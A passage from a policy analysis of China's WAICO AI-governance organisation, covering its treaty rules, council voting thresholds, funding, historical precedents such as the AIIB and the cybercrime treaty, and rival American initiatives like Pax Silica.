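Some of this influence can help the other members too. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg studied the chairs of negotiations in the European Union, the world trade system and UN environmental conferences. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), he argued that governments let a chair control the procedure because talks otherwise tend to stall. Chairs then use this control to help everyone reach a deal, and also to tilt the deal towards their own side. An organisation of 38 governments needs somebody to prepare its meetings, but a prospective member needs to know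 how easily the others can correct what the host prepares.

### What the treaty says

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the WAICO agreement, and the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) has gone through it article by article. The agreement creates two permanent organs, a secretariat and a council in which every member has one vote. The council makes the decisions and can set up further bodies as needed.

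The council elects a chairperson at its annual meeting "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The treaty doesn't say what the chairperson may do, and Magliveras expects the council to settle this in its rules of procedure. Regional balance is also supposed to guide secretariat staffing, but Sytnik points out that there is no fixed rotation between regions for either the chair or the staff. Members who wanted to stop the same few countries from holding the important posts would have to rely on persuasion or votes.

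According to Magliveras, WAICO's functions go well beyond technical standards. Members are to align their AI development strategies and governance rules, cooperate on science and training, and bring global AI governance closer to the work of the UN. They will also build a platform to match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it. China would be by far the largest supplier on such a platform, so it has a commercial interest in how the platform works and which products qualify.

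Addressing AI risks is one of the treaty's four purposes. The other three concern human-centred AI that is available to all, a non-discriminatory environment for development, and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. A council could spend nearly all its time on these three without departing from the treaty. Most members may want this focus, in which case China would not have to impose it.

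Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from its discussions. This seems a long way off, because the functions he lists are aligning, coordinating and building consensus. A member that objected to binding rules could fairly argue that it had never agreed to them.

WAICO's council must approve each new member. Developing Telecoms' *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO* reports that the agreement rules out conditions based on a country's values or system of government. This protects democracies as well as dictatorships from exclusion, but it also means European members could not make respect for human rights a condition of entry. A member can leave after giving at least one year's notice and paying what it owes.

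### Counting the votes

The council tries to decide by consensus. If members still disagree "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. A meeting is valid only if at least two-thirds of all members attend.

If all 38 members vote, 26 can pass a decision and 13 can block it. If only 26 members attend, the minimum for a meeting, 18 can pass a decision and nine can block it. Under the usual UN practice, members who abstain don't count as voting. If WAICO follows this practice and ten of those 26 abstain, 11 votes will be enough to pass a decision.

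The table shows what would happen if more Western countries joined the current signatories. The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada. The last row adds all 27 EU countries, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

| Members voting | Needed to pass | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of the 38 signatories | 18 | 9 |
| All 38 signatories | 26 | 13 |
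| 45, if the G7 joins | 30 | 16 |
| 69, if the EU countries, US, UK, Canada and Japan join | 46 | 24 |

If only the G7 joined, its seven members could argue, delay a consensus and put their objections on record, but they would need nine others to vote with them to block a decision. Critics of joining have most reason to fear this situation.

If all 31 Western entrants joined, they could block any decision without help from the 38 current signatories. They could do so even by staying away, since the signatories alone would fall short of the 46 needed for a meeting. But to pass anything, the entrants would need votes from 15 signatories, while the signatories would need only eight votes from the entrants. So the entrants could block a bad standard on censorship much more easily than they could get WAICO to adopt a good one on testing AI models.

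These figures exaggerate Beijing's power by counting all the present signatories as a Chinese bloc. Sytnik counts seven of the eleven BRICS members among them: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. Even if all seven voted together, they would be six short of a blocking minority. She also notes that the BRICS declaration from Delhi in September 2026 praised the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains, and has good reason to avoid voting automatically with anyone.

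On paper, 26 other members could also adopt a standard over China's objections. In practice, they would be reluctant to outvote the host, which is also likely to be their main source of training and technology. The same dependence could help China gather the 25 allies it needs to pass a proposal, so the voting rules alone don't show how hard that would be.

### The first three members

The WAICO agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, according to Magliveras. China has ratified it and Russia's government has accepted it by resolution, so once Russia notifies China, only one more country is needed. WAICO could then begin with three members while 35 signatories were still consulting their parliaments.

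Magliveras warns that if WAICO had three members, two could hold a meeting and one could take a decision. One member could decide alone only if the other abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. But his general worry is justified. With three members present and voting, any two could decide everything, so China would need only one friendly government. The other two could also outvote China, though they would be unlikely to do that to the host in the organization's first month.

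The council's earliest decisions may matter more than most later ones. It still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations and settle how much each member pays. It could use those rules to decide who puts items on the agenda, how long members have to read a draft, and whether campaign groups or companies may attend.

Such rules are easier to adopt than to repeal. Suppose China and one other of the first three members adopt a rule that the secretariat draws up the agenda and members may add an item only with the chairperson's consent. Once all 38 signatories have ratified, changing this rule over opposition would take 26 votes, assuming the ordinary majority applies and everyone votes. China would then need 12 allies to keep the rule, but would have needed 25 to adopt it at that stage.

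However, Beijing would take a risk by exploiting the early period so openly. Signatories that have not ratified are free to stay out, and an organisation of three would embarrass a government that has announced 38 founding members. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO is truly multilateral and gives its members influence over decisions. A rule written to suit China would make that less likely. Beijing may therefore get better results from fair-looking procedures and a well-prepared secretariat than from a voting trick.

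After China ratified the WAICO agreement, its foreign ministry promised that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Yicai. Most signatories would probably have chosen the same priorities, but China announced them before any confirmed meeting of WAICO's council.

### Who pays?

The council will base members' annual contributions on the system of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, which sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed. Magliveras finds this choice of model puzzling, but the council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay.

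WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies, international organisations and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. The council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort WAICO's purposes. Sytnik notes that the treaty sets no limit on the share that a single donor can provide, requires no public register of donations, and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest.

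An invented example shows how this could shift the agenda. Suppose members contribute $20 million a year, and the Chinese government and Chinese companies offer another $60 million for training courses and AI projects. Three-quarters of WAICO's money would then come from China. Thirteen members could vote to refuse the gift, but many of them would be refusing courses for their own officials. They would also struggle to argue that the money distorted WAICO's purposes, since spreading access to AI is one of them. The secretariat would hire people to run courses, and safety could be neglected without anyone having decided to neglect it.

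Poor countries might be quite happy with this, because they would get training they could not otherwise afford. A treaty that forbade large gifts would mostly hurt them. The members that would lose out are those that wanted WAICO to do something else but were unwilling to fund it.

### Who knows enough to object?

Sytnik argues that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. This preparatory work may be China's biggest advantage in standards. She describes Beijing's long-standing policy of proposing standards, starting technical committees, placing its experts and companies in standards bodies, and writing Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes abroad. Few WAICO members could match even a small part of that effort.

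Suppose WAICO's secretariat asks a Chinese institute for a draft standard on chatbot safety. Some of the tests check whether a chatbot will explain how to spread a disease, while others check whether it produces content that threatens "social stability". Such a draft is plausible because the technical requirements for generative AI services that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 put violations of "core socialist values" first in the list of content that developers must screen. A ministry without AI specialists might accept the whole draft because it badly needs the disease tests.

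WAICO has no independent scientific panel that could tell members which tests reduce danger and which serve some other aim. Eight days after the signing ceremony, Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou proposed a much stronger design in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). It includes standing committees of AI safety specialists, a centre for evaluating the most advanced models, monitoring of members' compliance, and an advisory council in which governments, developers and the people affected by AI have an equal voice.

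Huang takes one of his models from civil aviation, where a country that departs from the international standards must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference. He credits this modest duty with producing a culture of compliance, because other governments can see which countries depart from the standards. A similar rule for AI would let China keep its own policies but require it to disclose where they differed from the common standard.

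A scholar at a Chinese state university can argue publicly for all this, which suggests that the subject isn't taboo in China. WAICO's council can set up new bodies, and it could use that power to create several of these. But it would need a consensus or a two-thirds majority, and governments that joined for training and technology may not want to spend money on inspectors.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

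Western governments faced a similar choice in 2015. Xi had proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013 to lend money for projects such as roads and power stations. The United States urged its allies to stay out, arguing that the bank might lend carelessly and ignore environmental and social standards. Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join anyway, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* about "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed Britain within a week. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, which did not include the United States or Japan.

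European governments joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while members were still negotiating its charter, so they could influence the text, but China kept its main privilege, a veto over major decisions. In March 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing had offered to give up a veto to attract them. Under the final charter, however, votes depend mostly on how much capital each member subscribes, and China started with about 26% of them. Major decisions such as electing the president, increasing the capital or amending the charter require 75% of the votes, so China can block them alone. It can't block an ordinary loan alone, because that needs only a majority of the votes cast.

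Both presidents have also been former Chinese vice ministers of finance. Jin Liqun held the post for ten years, and Zou Jiayi succeeded him in January 2026.

Yet the AIIB has not behaved like a branch of the Chinese government. Its founding agreement commits it to work closely with other development banks, and it financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. India became its largest borrower, although it refused to join China's Belt and Road programme and its soldiers fought a deadly border clash with Chinese troops in 2020. In March 2022 the bank suspended its business with Russia and Belarus because of the war in Ukraine, which Beijing had declined to condemn.

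European membership may explain some of this, but it is hard to say how much. The bank had another reason to be careful, because it raises money by selling bonds and wanted the highest credit rating so that it could borrow cheaply. Investors would have noticed if it had made reckless loans to borrowers close to Beijing.

China may have gained influence through the AIIB even if the bank lends well. In *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, Jing Qian, James Vreeland and Jianzhi Zhao (2023) found that developing countries among the AIIB's founders later took fewer infrastructure projects from the World Bank. If borrowers have another source of money, the United States loses some of its leverage through the World Bank. A Western government might accept that as fair competition, but it should still take the loss into account.

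Canada, however, immediately froze its dealings with the bank in June 2023, when Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian head of communications, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated the institution. Canada also began a review, which it extended that December. The bank called the accusations baseless and said that an internal review had found no evidence of undue political influence. Neither an internal review nor one employee's account can settle the matter. But Pickard's complaint was about the staff around the president, over whom a country's board votes give it little influence. Canada held about 1% of the shares, and its European partners did not follow its example.

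### A declaration under the hotel door

The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, is the more worrying precedent. China's internet regulator organised the first one in November 2014 and invited officials, academics and executives from Chinese and Western technology companies. Late on the night before the closing ceremony, the organisers pushed a draft declaration under the guests' hotel doors and asked for comments by early the next morning.

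The draft presented nine points as the participants' common view, including a call for all countries to respect each other's "internet sovereignty". Some guests objected, foreign journalists reported the story, and the organisers closed the conference without adopting the text.

The organisers in Wuzhen used nearly all the methods available to a host. They chose the guests and the subject, wrote the draft, and left almost no time to change it. They still failed to get it approved, because the guests could embarrass them. The next year they avoided this problem by issuing a "Wuzhen Initiative" in the name of the organising committee, which needed nobody else's approval. In 2022 they turned the conference into a permanent international organisation based in Beijing, with companies, institutions and individuals as members.

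### Bank or conference?

Legally, WAICO is much closer to the AIIB. Governments founded it by treaty and have votes in it, and a text that appeared overnight would need consensus or a two-thirds majority to become a WAICO decision. China's formal position is even weaker than at the AIIB. It would have no veto and less than 3% of the votes in a council of 38, about a tenth of its AIIB share.

But the influence China could have over WAICO looks more like its influence at Wuzhen than at the bank. Outsiders can check who received a bank's loan and whether the borrower built the road it was for. WAICO will mostly produce standards, courses and statements of shared principles. Their value depends on the wording, which the host is best placed to supply. WAICO also won't need a credit rating, and that need probably constrained the bank as much as any European director did. Developing Telecoms notes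 that China has taken great pains to say it won't lead the organisation, but the publication still expects WAICO to give Xi a forum for influencing international AI standards.

On balance, WAICO has formal rules like the bank's, but for now it works in practice like the conference. Joining would not give China control, since a new member would slightly dilute China's vote and could object to a bad draft. But a single Western member could do little more than object, and its objections would carry weight only if it sent people who understood the drafts.

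Western governments have also missed the chance to join WAICO while its founding agreement was being written. The Europeans joined the bank in March 2015, when its charter was unfinished and Beijing wanted them as members badly enough to discuss giving up a veto. The WAICO agreement is complete, and 38 governments have signed it. Its rules of procedure are probably the last large part of the design still open, and the council can adopt them as soon as it has three members.

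## What do Western governments give up by staying away?

Western governments have lost very little so far by staying out of WAICO, because it has hardly done anything. They could lose more once its council writes its procedures and its staff start running courses. The loss will vary by subject, because WAICO can't set credible limits on the most advanced AI models without the United States, which has most of the computing power, but China can train foreign engineers without Western help.

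### Who has joined

SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, names 37 of WAICO's 38 founding members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen are in Asia, where SESEC includes Russia, 13 are in Africa, five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three are in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No G7 or EU country has joined. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa signed on the first day, as did Cuba and Myanmar, so the members do not share a political system.

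SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is high for population, since the 37 countries have roughly 3.3 billion people, or about 40% of humanity. More than 40% of those people live in China.

Some of the countries Beijing presumably most wanted to recruit have stayed out, including four of the eleven BRICS members. The table is based on Sytnik's explanations.

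| Country | Position on WAICO | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| India | Outside | Wants to represent the Global South itself, and hosted its own AI summit |
| Egypt | Outside | Apparently keeping its options open between Chinese and American offers |
| Saudi Arabia | Outside | Building its AI infrastructure through deals with American companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Outside | Belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition |
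| Singapore | Considering an invitation | Also belongs to Pax Silica |

She thinks the question of Indian membership may come up again in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

Some other governments engage with both WAICO and other AI initiatives. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica in June 2026. Three weeks later its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, Xinhua reports. Togo sent its digital minister to sign the WAICO agreement, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Togo also takes part in a UN-backed AI commission alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Sytnik similarly advises Moscow to treat WAICO as one channel and keep talking to the other leaders in AI.

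### What do members expect to gain?

The best-known offer, Xi's 5,000 training places, comes to 1,000 a year. He offered them to developing countries in general, so a government may not need to join WAICO to get some. If China divided the places evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the main UN grouping of developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year, which would help a small ministry but not build an AI industry.

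Members probably hope for more from WAICO's plan to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it. Sytnik explains that the UN can't meet this demand because it gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but doesn't distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. An Iranian official quoted by Tehran Times described the bargain his country wants, in which China provides the technology and Iran provides specialists and places to apply it. Iran can't buy much of this technology from American companies, so it has more reason than most countries to like the plan.

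Developing countries had these priorities before WAICO existed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that first met in July 2026. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. WAICO, which Beijing founded, therefore offers what many governments were already asking for.

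The United States has meanwhile closed many of its own programmes. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, notes that Washington has shut down its development agency, USAID, and that AI Connect, a State Department training scheme, had held no events since November 2024. She counts two American funding announcements for AI capacity-building, worth $15 million and $33 million, and describes the partnership behind the second as inoperative. The European Union has allocated €500.5 million to research partnerships with Africa, but this covers much more than AI.

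Okolo wrote six months before the signing ceremony, and she argues for better American partnerships, not for joining a Chinese organisation. Germany could train a thousand Kenyan engineers without joining WAICO, though critics of Western absence often treat partnership and membership as the same thing. Before it joined WAICO, Malaysia told both Washington and Beijing that it wanted to work with them on AI.

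### Did Beijing invite the European Union?

In October 2026 the Brussels news site Rapporteur, formerly Euractiv, reported that Beijing had offered the European Commission a place in WAICO. According to the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, which relayed the story, the Commission told experts from the member states about the offer. It declined to comment when Rapporteur asked for confirmation and didn't say whether it had replied to Beijing.

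On 23 October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that the Commission had received an official invitation, Interfax reports. Both accounts could be true if a Chinese diplomat raised the idea informally and the Commission mentioned it to member states without regarding it as an invitation. It is also unclear what Beijing could have offered, since WAICO is open to states and the EU isn't one. Beijing may have meant observer status, which the council can give to intergovernmental organisations, or it may have hoped that European countries would join one by one.

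Regnier added that the EU already worked on AI risks with like-minded partners at the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and had recently joined Pax Silica. China belongs to the UN and the G20, so the EU is evidently willing to discuss AI with Chinese officials, but it doesn't want to do so in a body that China controls. Philenews suggests that Europe is also cautious because Washington would see any alignment with China on AI as hostile. American officials have drafted a warning that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to WAICO.

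The invitation to the United States was public but less direct. According to UA.News, Ambassador Xie Feng made it in an article for the *People's Daily* shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen, and wrote that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. About a week earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had invited all countries to join. An article in the Party's newspaper isn't a diplomatic proposal, and Xie didn't say what the United States would gain by joining.

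### Do members come to back China's positions?

Many WAICO members supported China long before they joined. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on China's treatment of people in Xinjiang. Twelve of the countries on SESEC's list had seats at the time. Ten of them, including China, voted against the debate, and Brazil and Malaysia abstained.

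Votes after 2026 cannot on their own show that WAICO won this loyalty. The United Arab Emirates also voted with China in 2022 but has since joined the American coalition instead of WAICO, so a government's vote on Xinjiang does not reliably predict which AI group it will choose.

Research on aid has the same problem of cause and effect. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Axel Dreher and colleagues studied Chinese state financing to African countries from 2000 to 2013, separating aid in the strict sense, such as grants and cheap loans, from more commercial lending. Foreign policy explained most of the pattern in aid, while economic interests better explained the commercial loans. In 2016, *The Economist* reported an estimate, based on such data, that an African country voting with China at the UN an extra 10% of the time would get 86% more Chinese aid on average.

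This effect is large, but it describes how China rewards countries, not how countries respond. If Beijing sends money to governments that already agree with it, recipients will vote with China more than others do even if the money changes nobody's mind. The United States also pays for votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when that country took a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. They could be more confident about the cause because seats rotate and the extra aid arrived when a country took its seat.

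Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) tried to work out whether trade with China changes how countries vote or whether friendly countries trade more with China. They compared African and Latin American countries between 1992 and 2006, using statistical methods meant to separate the two effects. Countries that traded more with China moved closer to it on foreign policy. But trade with China is worth far more to most of these countries than a few training places, so the result doesn't show how much influence China could gain through WAICO.

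The most relevant study for an organisation like WAICO is by David Bearce and Stacy Bondanella (2007), who found that governments that belong to the same international organisations gradually develop more similar interests. The effect was weak or absent in organisations with little structure. WAICO might therefore change its members' views over a decade or two if it acquires an active secretariat and working groups, but probably not if it remains an annual meeting with a training budget.

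Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's vision wholesale, because a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy about the internet won few of them over completely. Many of these governments are open to a state-centred approach to AI but also see value in human rights safeguards. Basu's forecast seems right in general, but China could still have plenty of influence, since it would hardly need wholesale agreement to get a particular testing standard adopted in Zambia.

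Researchers could measure WAICO's effect better than they can measure the effect of aid, because its members will ratify at different times. They could compare how early and late ratifiers vote on AI resolutions before and after joining. Most UN votes would be useless here because developing countries agree with China on many subjects, such as Palestinian statehood, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The cybercrime treaty

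Western governments have taken part in a project they disliked before. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. China voted in favour. The United States and the EU countries voted against because they preferred the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, but they still joined the negotiations.

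Taking part was worthwhile for them. Russia's 2021 draft would have covered extremism and incitement to subversive activities, and China later proposed criminalising the spread of false information that could cause serious social disorder, but neither proposal was adopted. The final list of crimes is mostly about hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. A government may refuse to help with an investigation if it has good grounds to think that the aim is to punish somebody for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Under Article 6, nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression.

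On the last day of negotiations, in August 2024, Iran asked for a vote on deleting that part of Article 6. It lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India were among the 23. Only 60 governments had opposed the whole project in 2019, so at least 42 others must have voted to keep the text. This supports Basu's view that developing countries don't reliably side with the authoritarian powers when they are offered an alternative.

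The voting rules also helped. In 2021 the Assembly had accepted a Brazilian amendment that required a two-thirds majority for contested decisions, so Russia and its allies couldn't pass a text with a bare majority.

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, think the safeguards are much too weak. The treaty lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence about any crime that carries a possible sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes insulting the ruler or having a gay relationship. The limits on surveillance depend largely on each country's own law. Countries may refuse political requests, as a democracy might, but they don't have to, so two dictatorships can still help each other.

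Critics can fairly say that Western governments also gave the treaty a respectability it would otherwise have lacked. It began as a Russian project with 79 supporters, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. The EU, Britain, China and Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

But the 79 governments had enough votes to start negotiations without the West, and would probably have produced a worse treaty. Western countries could have stayed out of that treaty too, but a blogger in Venezuela would have had no such choice. She is somewhat better off with a treaty that leaves out the false-information crime that China proposed. This is a matter of judgement, but that benefit is probably worth the added respectability, mainly because courts can apply the safeguards as legal text, whereas the respectability consists of nobody having voted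 against the treaty.

The cybercrime talks are an imperfect precedent for WAICO, whose treaty is already finished. Sixty governments entered those talks together, with experienced lawyers, before anyone had agreed on a text. A closer comparison would be a large group of democracies joining WAICO at once, which nobody has proposed.

### Washington's other empty seats

The United States has also been leaving bodies that China did not found. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations. Basu singles out the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. He adds that the State Department has lost much of its staff and budget for cyber diplomacy, and that Chinese companies, academics and government-organised campaign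 groups are moving into the gap.

It is hard to see what Washington gains by leaving the Freedom Online Coalition. Boycotting WAICO at least withholds American prestige from a rival. China gets no prestige from the coalition, so leaving it only weakens the governments that most often oppose Chinese positions.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, both limited to non-military matters. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may have the same nationality. The panel publishes an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the UN must disclose any voluntary contributions that pay for participants' travel. WAICO's treaty does not require such a panel or such disclosure.

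A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

That description doesn't fit well with a panel that can't make recommendations. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A more reasonable version of the American objection is that a panel that defines the risks also influences which rules look necessary, and that governments may later try to expand its powers. The resolution says that the Assembly may consider broadening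 the mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. But a government with that worry has a reason to follow the panel closely, and losing a vote by 117 to 2 doesn't prevent the panel's powers from growing.

Western governments have lost little in practice so far. Two American scientists sit on the panel despite their government's vote. In Geneva that July, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about growth, adoption and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation at the working level. The EU sent Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's department for digital policy, who asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States therefore took part, but with less influence than it could have had.

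### When does an empty seat matter?

The classic warning against boycotts comes from a dispute about China. In January 1950 the Soviet Union walked out of the UN Security Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. Its delegate stayed away until August, so when North Korea invaded the South in June, he was not there to veto the Council's call for UN members to defend South Korea.

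Moscow lost so much because it had a veto, the Council could act without it, and the action directly affected Soviet interests. None of these is quite true of the West and WAICO. A new member has no veto, and for now WAICO makes no decisions that bind outsiders. Its standards could still affect Western companies. If Kenya and Indonesia required AI systems sold to their governments to pass a WAICO test, an American company would have to pass it or lose the business, whether or not the United States had a vote.

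Governments that stay away also can't answer accusations made at the meetings. At the Beijing meeting that Tehran Times calls WAICO's first summit, an Iranian diplomat said that the United States and Israel had used AI in a war in which 168 pupils died at a school in Minab. Neither country belongs to WAICO, so neither had a member's right to reply. If such charges appear in WAICO's texts year after year, governments that never examined the evidence may start to treat them as settled.

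China has argued that countries outside a treaty have no say in its decisions. During a dispute over where to put the secretariat of a treaty on marine life in the high seas, the US State Department welcomed a joint offer from Chile and Belgium to host it. Global Times' *US has no say in BBNJ secretariat location, Chinese FM says* reports the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that the United States had no say because it was not a party, and that all the parties should decide such matters together. WAICO's members had no such choice, since the agreement they signed already put the headquarters in Shanghai.

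A government's absence can also damage the body it stays away from. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty from 1988. Western delegations negotiated for two weeks, decided that the result could give states more control over the internet, and refused to sign. Eighty-nine countries signed and 55, including India and Kenya, did not. The old treaty continued to apply to the countries that refused, so nobody could claim that the new one expressed the world's view. But the Western governments refused only after taking part in the negotiations, and being there helped them explain their objections to countries like Kenya.

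The absence of the United States similarly weakens WAICO's claims on advanced AI. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If WAICO's council adopted a limit on training dangerous models, it would apply to a small share of the machines that could train them. Few people would believe Beijing if it called this a global standard. The absence of India, the most populous country, also weakens WAICO's claim to speak for the Global South.

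WAICO can train officials whether or not Western governments join. A government in Africa that wants help setting up a data centre doesn't care whether Canada is on the council. Over time, its engineers may come to prefer the Chinese systems and tests they learned on. A Western boycott would not prevent this; Western governments would have to pay for a better alternative.

WAICO's claim to be global also depends on the alternatives. For now the UN has a much better claim, since all 193 of its members were eligible to take part in the July dialogue, about five times as many as have signed up to WAICO. But Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are also supposed to work out then which AI questions governments consider most urgent. If the dialogue then lapses because the United States does not want to be involved,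 WAICO, in Shanghai, will be the one obvious option left for developing countries that want to discuss AI every year with a large group of other governments.

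## Are Western AI governance initiatives any less self-interested?

Western AI initiatives are about as self-interested as China's. The United States openly wants other countries to buy American AI, and the European Union's rules give it some control over products made elsewhere. Like China, both also offer other countries something useful. A government that rejects WAICO merely because China gains from it should reject most American and European proposals for the same reason. It may still have good reasons, unrelated to the sponsors' motives, to prefer some Western proposals.

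### Selling the American stack

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, three days before China published its own plan. The American plan says the country must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would help ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology", according to ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*. Critics of WAICO would cite a similar statement from a Chinese foreign minister as evidence of China's self-interest.

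The plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the administration's complaint that such bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It adds that the administration still wants the United States to take part, because China may otherwise fill the gap. Washington's withdrawal from 66 international organisations fits poorly with that aim.

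Basu objects that the plan's only diplomacy is countering China, and that Washington has no agenda of its own for these bodies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the effort to counter China there, but finds that the plan treats partners mostly as potential customers or obstacles. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that a country worried about its sovereignty may prefer an open Chinese model to a contract with an American provider.

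At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use the American AI stack "from the bottom up", starting with the chips. Werbach thinks the administration expects this to help American innovation and preserve the government's leverage over increasingly powerful AI. Foreign analysts suspect that China wants much the same from its own exports.

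Washington also offered its partners some useful things. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, a new fund at the World Bank, and a scheme to include foreign AI companies in American export packages. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said buyers could keep sensitive data within their borders. He also warned that developing countries were falling behind in AI, as Xi did in Shanghai five months later.

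The export programme has had a slow start. Seventy-eight companies applied to take part, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, relays a Politico report that many of the biggest American AI companies doubted it would do much for foreign sales. A government order that undercut the sales pitch also unnerved executives. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its latest models for every foreign national, even those living in the United States. The US government later reversed the order, but a hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of those models would have lost it without warning, for reasons unrelated to Kenya.

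### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy and chips needed for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the Pax Silica declaration by August 2026, and 35 to a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the Pax Silica declaration. The signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and keep their data networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". They don't name China or mention human rights or democracy. Members now include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, so "Western" is a loose description of the group. In the Opportunity Statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments support "pro-innovation regulation" and plan to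 look for ways to export "our AI stack" together.

American officials call Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. "Positive-sum" seems fair, because the United States gets minerals and allies who may coordinate their export controls with its own, while its partners get investment and faster shipping through Panama. When the EU signed in June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promised new opportunities for European business.

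The second part became harder to believe on 14 August, when Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, officials wrote that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and there is no public confirmation that Washington has sent it.

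The State Department has since said something similar on the record, stating in October that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. A government could still argue that it had not engaged "substantively" if it had only signed WAICO's agreement and attended a meeting.

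### Kazakhstan joins both

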